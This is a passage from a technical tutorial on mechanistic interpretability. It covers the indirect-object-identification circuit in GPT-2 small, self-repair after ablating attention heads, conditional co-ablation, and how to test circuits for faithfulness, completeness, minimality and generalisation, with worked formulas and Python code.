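Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. Reversing the position alone makes the model prefer the wrong name, while reversing the word alone only halves the logit difference. The two effects are nearly additive, so Wang and colleagues approximated the logit difference as $2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{word}}$, where $s_{\text{position}}$ is +1 or −1 and $s_{\text{word}}$ is +1, 0 or −1. The formula is too low in all six cases, by 0.14 to 0.45.

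The position information seems to be relative. Adding text at the start of the sentence shifts both "John" tokens equally, and replacing the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on these longer prompts barely changed the logit difference (from 3.56 to 3.57).

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", not the first, so an earlier head must have written the first one's position there. Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to the token after the first. They rely on heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token and write its identity to the current position.

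To check the source of the position information, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these duplicate-token and induction heads with their output on prompts that reversed the position. The resulting drop was at least 88% as large as the one from patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated word but not its position caused less than 8% of that drop. So these heads supply the position, but it is less clear where the S-inhibition heads get the word itself.

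### The circuit

The table puts the pieces in order for a prompt in which John gives something to Mary.

| Type of head | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The token after the first "John" | The first "John" | Lets induction heads find that token |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | The first "John" | Records that "John" is repeated, and where |
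| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | The token after the first "John" | The same |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | The second "John" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit for "Mary" |

The duplicate-token and induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads in parallel. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less distinct attention patterns and seem to act mainly on the S-inhibition heads' keys. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative name movers may be a form of hedging that limits the model's loss when it predicts the wrong name, but they didn't test this.

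These 18 heads are not the whole circuit, which has 26. Wang and colleagues found the other eight while testing the last prediction.

The circuit contains only attention heads, but the task also depends on MLPs. Ablating the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other MLP alone did little, but ablating the other 11 together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact in their other experiments, so the circuit explains how the model moves information between positions but not everything it does with that information.

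If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, as the circuit implies, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the middle of the passage that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day". The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the mistakes. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit, but the result is still useful support because the passages differ from the ones they used to find the heads.

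### Which token to corrupt

A researcher who stopped at step 3 would have missed two of the three name movers, partly because of the choice of corrupted prompt. The notebook corrupts the repeated name. The table compares the heads that Zhang and Nanda detected on 500 prompts when they corrupted that name with those they detected when they replaced the two names in the first clause instead.

| Corrupted tokens | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
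|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, **9.9** | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Repeated name | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, **9.9** | 10.7 |
| First two names | Logit difference | **9.6, 9.9, 10.0** | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First two names | Probability | **9.9** | None |
| First two names | KL divergence | **9.6, 9.9, 10.0** | None |

The name movers are in bold. Corrupting the first two names finds all three, but only if the metric is logit difference or KL divergence. Corrupting the repeated name finds only one with either metric shown.

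This is likely because "Mary" is still available to copy when only the repeated name changes, so patching an S-inhibition head can redirect all the name movers. Patching a single name mover changes only that head's contribution.

Neither set of prompts alone would have revealed the circuit. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens in turn where the task allows it. Because they still missed some heads, they conclude that finding the full circuit also took path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

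### The remaining prediction

Five of the six predictions have now passed, though some more convincingly than others. The evidence that the name movers copy names is strong because it comes from both the weights and real runs, and path patching confirms that their output affects the answer. The name movers' attention is less selective than the hypothesis implies, since an average of 0.59 on the right name leaves 0.41 for other tokens. The account of the earlier heads is less complete because Wang and colleagues did not use the weights to check how the duplicate-token heads detect a match or how the induction heads produce a position signal.

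These results don't show that the model needs the name movers. Path patching changed one head at a time and held the others fixed, so it measured what each head contributes in a normal run, not what the model would do without it. If the model gets the name from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, removing all three should eliminate most of the 3.56 logit difference.

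## Why removing an important component may change little

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroed heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The sixth prediction said that it should collapse. (Their baseline is below 3.56 probably because the answer in their prompts is always the first of the two names. The four sentences in the previous section averaged 2.56 in that case.)

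This is partly because the circuit's remaining eight heads, in layers 9 to 11, raise the logit for the right name when the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues called these heads backup name movers.

Later components can partly compensate for an ablated one, which is called self-repair. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't show that the component did nothing. In the intact model, the three name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, yet removing them lowered it by only 0.28.

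### Direct and total effects

The two figures are a total and a direct effect, which the path patching code compared for head 9.9. The total effect lets everything later respond to the replaced activation, while the direct effect keeps everything else at its clean value. If $Y$ is the logit difference, $z'$ the replacement for activation $z$, and $M$ the other components' activations,

$$\begin{aligned}
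\text{total} &= Y(\mathrm{do}(z \leftarrow z')) - Y_{\text{clean}}\\
\text{direct} &= Y(\mathrm{do}(z \leftarrow z',\; M \leftarrow M_{\text{clean}})) - Y_{\text{clean}}
\end{aligned}$$

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. For the name movers, self-repair is roughly −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24.

The code below continues from the previous section and measures both effects. With `frozen=True`, it holds every other head and every MLP at its cached value.

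```python
movers = [(9, 6), (9, 9), (10, 0)]

def edit(layer, heads, frozen):
    name = f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z"
    def fn(z, hook):
        z = (cache[name] if frozen else z).clone()
        for l, h in heads:
            if l == layer:
                z[:, -1, h] = 0
        return z
    return name, fn

def keep(name):
    return name, lambda x, hook: cache[name].clone()

def effect(heads, frozen=False):
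    hooks = [edit(l, heads, frozen) for l in range(12)]
    if frozen:
        hooks += [keep(f"blocks.{l}.hook_mlp_out") for l in range(12)]
    return score(model.run_with_hooks(clean, fwd_hooks=hooks)) - base

total = effect(movers)
held = effect(movers, frozen=True)
direct_effect = -sum(direct[l, h].item() for l, h in movers)
print(total, held, direct_effect)
```

In the `held` run, only the final normalisation can still respond. The last line of arithmetic removes that response too, because the contributions in `direct` use the clean run's standard deviation. The gap between `total` and `held` therefore measures the response of later heads and MLPs, and the gap between `held` and `direct_effect` measures the effect of rescaling.

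### Two ways to restore 70%

Suppose head X contributes 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.5, and a later head Y makes up for 70% of the loss when X is removed. Y could do this by contributing more, as a backup head does. Y could also normally cancel part of X's contribution and stop when there is nothing left to cancel, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

| | Y is a backup | Y cancels part of X |
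|---|---|---|
| Y's contribution in the intact model | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Y's contribution without X | +1.7 | 0 |
| Logit difference, intact | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Remove X | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Remove X and freeze Y | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Remove Y only | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Remove both | 1.2 | 2.9 |

In both cases, removing X alone gives a total effect of −0.6, and removing X with Y frozen gives a direct effect of −2.0. Removing both heads exposes the hidden damage only if Y is a backup, in which case the drop is 2.3, compared with 0.9 for the sum of the two separate drops.

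### How much comes back

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts. They compared how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original top answer before and after the replacement.

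For most layers, ablation lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation can also break later components that rely on the layer. Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The increased attention contribution accounted for more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early, and the MLPs accounted for almost all of it by layer 23 of 32.

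Those experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary text. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. On some tokens, removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

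They don't think this makes ablation useless for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a large effect reduced by 70% still stands out, though a borderline component's effect may not. On a narrow task, the repair can be almost complete. For the name movers, only 11% of the direct effect was visible.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Some self-repair needs no later head or MLP. Removing a head usually lowers the standard deviation that the final normalisation divides by, so every remaining contribution counts for slightly more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the standard deviations before and after, and no later component changes, the correct token's logit changes by

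$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{direct effect}.$$

If the logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. This drop is nearly 40% smaller than the 0.5 predicted by the direct effect alone.

For one head of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found a ratio above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For this reason, they recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation.

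Across models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough because they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. The same average could arise if rescaling more than made up for the entire direct effect on 30% of tokens and for none of it on the rest. Later heads and MLPs account for the rest of the self-repair. Within the MLPs, a few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons responded on different prompts.

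Rescaling should matter less when the metric is a logit difference, because the first term then multiplies that difference instead of the full logit. If the difference is 2.57, a ratio of 1.02 adds only 0.05.

### What compensates for the name movers

Gong and colleagues added up the direct contributions of three groups of heads before and after zeroing the name movers.

| | Intact | Name movers removed |
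|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.17, so the backups account for only about half the compensation. Part of the rest probably comes from the negative name movers. Head 10.7 repeatedly appeared among the eight heads whose direct contribution changed most, which is consistent with anti-erasure.

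To test whether the backup heads' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name mover heads and froze the backups at their clean outputs. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than it did when the backups could respond. This is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained, perhaps because other heads compensated again.

They also compared joint ablation with the sum of single ablations:

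| Heads zeroed | Sum of separate drops | Drop when zeroed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks unimportant when the other is left intact. Zeroing both does almost twice as much damage as the sum of zeroing each alone, while the effects of random heads roughly add up. Zeroing both still leaves about half of the logit difference, so the sixth prediction was wrong as stated. The name movers supply most of the direct signal in an ordinary run, but the model can still favour the right name without them.

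### Why models repair themselves

It isn't obvious why a trained model should still work so well after heads are removed, since this never happens in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout may contribute in GPT-2, but it can't be the general explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it and showed the same effect. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates sometimes break a component by accident, which would favor networks that are robust to such failures, but they didn't test this.

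Rushing and Nanda discuss another idea, iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and many layers reduce whatever error remains. If one head fails to copy the name, the signal that a name is needed stays in the stream, and a later head acts on it. Some evidence supports this idea. The backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and they start doing so on the IOI task if a researcher gives them the residual stream that the name movers read. A head in GPT-2 medium also contributed less when researchers added its own output to its input. But previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, and repeated corrections of a draft don't easily explain circuits with several dependent steps. Rushing and Nanda also warn that some self-repair, like the rescaling, may be a by-product of unnatural activations.

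Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on at all. In their account, later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and ablation only releases that opposition. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to a series of "doses" λ. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal drops below some level. They predicted a straight line instead:

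$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is a later component's contribution to the correct verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and a negative slope $\gamma$ means the contribution grows as the signal weakens. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, and the 16 with positive slopes reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ±½ well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the line, all with negative slopes.

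Gong and colleagues' data are consistent with this account. When they reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, the backups' output grew to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its normal size, with no sign of a threshold. However, a straight line can fit both a backup that gradually contributes more and a head that gradually cancels less. The line also doesn't explain why training produces these slopes. It held only for doses between −1 and 1, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions for having weights that favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity.

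### Conditional co-ablation

If self-repair can hide a component, a researcher needs a way to find what is compensating for it. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate's ablation effect twice, with the primary components present and with them removed. The score is the increase. For a candidate $u$ and a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers,

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big),$$

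where $z_A$ is the vector of logits with the components in $A$ ablated. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits. It is the variance of the change, weighted by the clean next-token probabilities $p_i$ and averaged over prompts:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

A simple case shows why the second measurement is necessary. Let $q$ be 1 if the name movers are present and 0 if they aren't, and let $b$ be the same for a backup. Suppose that together they add $q + (1-q)b$ to the logit of the right name, which is the OR gate from the section on activation patching. When $q = 1$, their contribution is 1 whatever $b$ is, so ablating the backup does nothing and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. An irrelevant head gives the same results, so neither single ablation nor attribution patching can distinguish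 it from the backup. When $q = 0$, the contribution equals $b$, and ablating the backup removes all of it.

With the `effect` function above, a version that uses the logit difference takes two lines:

```python
u = (10, 6)                                       # a backup name mover
print(effect([u]), effect(movers + [u]) - effect(movers))
```

A second number much more negative than the first suggests a backup. For example, head 10.6's direct contribution rises from 0.07 in the intact model to 0.21 after the name movers are removed.

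Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small by conditional co-ablation score and checked where the eight known backups placed. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 by chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for AtP*, the best attribution method on the intact model, and 0.603 for single ablation. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, because that method also gives high ranks to heads that mattered all along.

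To check that the result depends on which heads were removed, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. Removing the 16 closest matches gave an average AUC of only 0.40. Freezing the normalisation raised the AUC for the real name movers to 0.983, so rescaling didn't create the signal.

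Despite the high AUC, only four of the top eight heads were known backups. Measurements of the intact model can also do much better than 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers gave 0.93. Ranking them by attention from "to" to the right name gave 0.96, but this requires knowing what the backups do. Real backups aren't completely dormant, so measurements of the intact model can pick up activity that the simple case rules out.

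No one has labelled the backups in other models, so the evidence there is less direct. In eight models from six families, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten heads selected with each method in turn, then measured how much worse the model predicted repeated text. The heads selected with their own method did more damage than random heads in all eight models, and more than the next ten induction heads in five. But heads selected with single ablation did more damage than theirs in three models, and those selected with AtP* did slightly more on average (6.86 times the random damage, against 6.70). Greater damage also doesn't prove that the selected heads were backups, because removing any important head would do some damage.

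### What to do after a null result

If zeroing a head barely changes the logit difference, a researcher should measure the head's direct effect, with later components and the normalisation frozen, before rejecting the hypothesis that the head matters. If the direct effect is large, the head was contributing and something compensated for its loss.

A small direct effect isn't enough to reject the hypothesis either, because some heads, such as the duplicate-token heads, affect the output only through later heads. Ablating one of these heads alone may also change little if another head does the same job. The researcher should therefore also ablate the head together with likely substitutes, such as heads with similar attention patterns or high conditional scores.

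Removing the components together has to cause a larger drop than the sum of the drops from removing each one separately, and random sets of the same size should show no such excess. If neither test finds an effect, the researcher can reasonably reject the hypothesis for those prompts, unless the heads tested did not include the real substitute.

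## Checking that a located component matters for the behaviour

A component can also look more important than it is. Suppose zeroing a head lowers the logit difference by 0.5. Zeroing many other heads might lower it just as much. The head might help on half of the prompts and have no effect on the rest, or the model might need it for all text, not just for this behaviour. "This component matters for this behaviour" can therefore mean up to six different things, each with its own test.

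| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Necessity: the behaviour depends on the component | Ablate it and see whether the score drops |
| Sufficiency: the component can produce the behaviour | Ablate everything else and see whether the score survives |
| It matters more than other components do | Ablate random sets of the same size and type |
| Consistency: the model uses it throughout the task | Locate components separately for each prompt and count how often this one recurs |
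| Specificity: it serves this task in particular | Ablate the components found for other tasks and compare the damage |
| Generalisation: the result holds beyond the original prompts | Repeat the measurement on prompts that played no part in finding it |

Researchers usually test sufficiency on a whole circuit, because a single component seldom produces a behaviour alone.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

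Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ a circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is ablated. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the components in $K$. Wang and colleagues judged the IOI circuit by three criteria:

$$\begin{aligned}
\textbf{Faithfulness:}\quad & |F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small.}\\
\textbf{Completeness:}\quad & |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C.\\
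\textbf{Minimality:}\quad & \text{for every } v \in C \text{ there is a } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ for which}\\
& |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large.}
\end{aligned}$$

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of a mechanism. If a model has two identical chains of components, either of which gives the right answer, a circuit containing only one chain is perfectly faithful. The completeness test detects the missing chain by removing the same components $K$ from both the circuit and the model. When $K$ is the whole chain in the circuit, the circuit is left empty and scores nothing, while the model still has the other chain and scores as well as before.

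The same example shows why the minimality test also removes a set $K$. In a circuit that contains both chains, removing any one component changes nothing, so every component looks unnecessary. Once the other chain is removed as $K$, each remaining component is essential.

The IOI circuit's logit difference is within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of it. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test for completeness, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets from a greedy search for the worst case. Random subsets and whole classes gave small differences, but the greedy search found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference, so the circuit isn't complete. The subsets it found mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has explained them. The circuit passed only a weak test of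 minimality, in which removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference for some $K$.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers and with fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. It differed from the model by only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it would be the better circuit. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was less complete.

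Many researchers report faithfulness as the ratio $F(C)/F(M)$, which can go far above 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses a slightly different formula and reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one type of ambiguous sentence in Pythia-70M. Adding more features to the circuit brought the score closer to 1, slowly and unevenly.

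Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, uses a score based on KL divergence, which penalises such overshooting:

$$f = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence with every connection cut. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an empty circuit, and it can't exceed 1.

### How the score depends on the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) changed one choice in the test at a time and showed that the 87% figure depends heavily on how the test is run.

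| Choice | Original test | Variation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Heads | Connections between components | Much higher |
| Replacement | Mean | Resample | Lower |
| Token positions | Those the circuit specifies | All | Lower |
| Prompts used for the mean | About seven per template | More | Higher |
| Averaging | Average the logit differences, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

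Ablating connections, as path patching does, is arguably the better test, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections. But ablating connections at the specified positions gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues note that seeing this result would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

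The scores also vary widely between prompts. Even with the method fixed, the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

Researchers can test a circuit by noising everything outside it or by denoising the circuit itself. Denoising is more lenient because components outside the circuit can read the restored activations and help produce the answer.

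Better measurement can't remove all of this sensitivity. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer built by Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a model's weights. The program calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One connection in the model supplies only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the circuit doesn't need the connection unless zero ablation is used instead, which destroys the information.

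Three automated discovery methods based on resampling had failed to recover the zero-ablation circuit, which earlier researchers had treated as the correct answer. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the resampling circuit and applied each one to connections between components, all three scored perfectly. A statement that a circuit is 87% faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompts, the ablation and the metric.

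### Matched controls

Removing almost any components does some damage, so Li and Subramani subtract the damage from a random set $R$, matched in size and type, when they define necessity:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{without } R) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{without } C)}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

If a model scores 90% intact, 75% without a random set of components the same size as the circuit, and 30% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5. Reporting only the fall from 90% to 30% would overstate the circuit's importance, because it includes the 15 points that the model also loses without the random set.

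Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size is also a standard check on sufficiency, but it can be very easy to pass. Khadka trained an agent to find circuits by pruning GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections, then tried the agent on seven tasks it hadn't seen. Its circuits had 480 to 1,175 connections, and random sets of the same size were unfaithful on all seven tasks. This is expected, since a random 2–4% of the connections will miss nearly all of those that matter. Khadka's comparison with earlier studies is more informative. The agent's circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that those studies had named for six of the tasks.

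For a claim about token positions, the control is the same patch at other positions. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, wanted to know whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out first. They replace the activations at the reasoning tokens with ones from a run without reasoning and measure $\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}$, the fall in the answer's log-probability. They then do the same at an equal number of random other positions, averaged over several draws, to get $\Delta_{\text{control}}$. Their score for each layer is

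$$\frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{reasoning}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}},$$

with safeguards for cases where both drops are tiny. Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.5. A low score in a late layer doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning, because attention may already have moved the information to other positions.

### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

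Words such as "small" and "large" in the three criteria leave room for judgement. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced these judgements with five statistical tests. In each test, they reject a null hypothesis if the data would be less than 5% likely under it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of prompts | Not rejected |
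| Independence | The score without the circuit is unrelated to the intact model's score | Not rejected |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection does more than removing an irrelevant one, over 90% of the time | Not rejected for any connection |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one, at most 90% of the time | Rejected |

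The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant connections. Shi and colleagues create them by adding to the circuit a random path from input to output, then removing one of the new connections. They repeated this 10,000 times for the IOI circuit.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two come from Tracr models, so their true structure is known. Two come from toy transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The last two come from GPT-2 small. They are the IOI circuit and the greater-than circuit, which completes a date range with a later year.

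| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Removing 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, or about 50% of the greater-than circuit's, left faithfulness roughly unchanged. Even so, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, a much harder control than random circuits of their own size.

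In the partial necessity tests, removing any of the four circuits from GPT-2 small and the toy models did more damage than removing equally many connections from outside it. But when Shi and colleagues used activations from a corrupted prompt as replacements, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit also did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This can happen because replacing everything gives the model's ordinary output on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes activations from the two prompts, and the result may score further from the original. The anomaly disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

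A circuit passes the equivalence, independence or minimality test if the researcher fails to reject the null hypothesis, so it can pass because the researcher used too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests wrongly pass a circuit. The IOI circuit's failures are therefore stronger evidence than the induction circuit's passes.

### Testing on fresh prompts

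The top-scoring component in a sweep will usually look more important than it is, because the particular prompts used are likely to have raised its score above its real effect. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any effect, and that each measured recovery has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best head will score about 2.6 standard errors above zero, or 0.13. On new prompts, its average recovery would be zero.

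Measuring the chosen components again on the same prompts repeats any chance effects that led to their selection. The remedy is to split the prompts before the sweep, choose components with one part and measure their effects on the other. Choosing the size of a circuit is also a form of selection. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied language models that accept audio and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8. A circuit that only just passes such a threshold on one set of prompts may fall below it on another, so its faithfulness also needs to be measured on held-out prompts.

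Held-out prompts should differ from the originals in whatever way the claim is supposed to generalise. If they use the same 15 templates with new names, they test only generalisation to new names. Testing a claim about indirect objects in general requires new templates too.

The code below measures how much ablating the four S-inhibition heads reduces performance on held-out prompts, and compares this with the effect of ablating each of 199 random sets of four heads. `held` contains the tokenised held-out prompts, `held_answers` contains the right and wrong names for each, and `reference` contains a set of prompts with varied names. All prompts have the same length.

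```python
import random

_, ref = model.run_with_cache(reference, names_filter=lambda n: n.endswith("hook_z"))
mean_z = torch.stack([ref[f"blocks.{l}.attn.hook_z"][:, -1].mean(0) for l in range(12)])

def diffs(logits):                                # one value per prompt
    pair = logits[:, -1].gather(1, held_answers)
    return pair[:, 0] - pair[:, 1]

intact = diffs(model(held))

def damage(heads):
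    def ablate(layer):
        def fn(z, hook):
            z = z.clone()
            for l, h in heads:
                if l == layer:
                    z[:, -1, h] = mean_z[l, h]
            return z
        return f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z", fn
    out = model.run_with_hooks(held, fwd_hooks=[ablate(l) for l in range(12)])
    return intact - diffs(out)

chosen = [(7, 3), (7, 9), (8, 6), (8, 10)]
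others = [(l, h) for l in range(12) for h in range(12) if (l, h) not in chosen]

real = damage(chosen)
control = [damage(random.sample(others, len(chosen))).mean().item() for _ in range(199)]
p = (1 + sum(c >= real.mean().item() for c in control)) / 200

rows = torch.randint(len(real), (1000, len(real)))
low, high = real[rows].mean(1).quantile(torch.tensor([0.025, 0.975]))
print(real.mean().item(), (low.item(), high.item()), p)
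```

The p-value is the share of all sets, including the chosen one, that did at least as much damage as the chosen set. With 199 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones would be a stricter control.

The last lines calculate a bootstrap interval for how much the average might vary with a different sample of prompts. The code draws 1,000 new samples from the existing prompts, with repeats allowed, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of their averages. Guo and colleagues also use 1,000 resamples, and they keep each prompt's original score together with its scores after the two interventions. Comparing each prompt with itself removes the variation from some prompts being easier than others.

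If many of the prompts share a template, their effects are probably similar, and the interval will be too narrow. Resampling whole templates instead of single prompts fixes this. Neither way of resampling accounts for the choice of ablation or metric, which Miller and colleagues found could change the score a great deal.

Testing many components also produces false positives, as a sweep with a cut-off of two standard deviations does. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144 ≈ 0.00035 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A researcher who chooses ten heads using the first set of prompts, then tests only those ten on the held-out set, can use a threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005.

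In the minimality test of Shi and colleagues, rejecting the null hypothesis identifies a connection as superfluous. Correcting for multiple testing makes rejection harder and so makes a circuit more likely to pass, but the IOI circuit still failed.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass all of these tests and still reveal little about the task. The discovery method may have averaged over prompts that the model handles in different ways, or the circuit may consist of parts that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani tested for both problems in five models on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

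They scored components with two gradient-based estimates, RelP and a version of integrated gradients called EAP-IG. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the 10% of components with the highest scores formed that prompt's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contained every component that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

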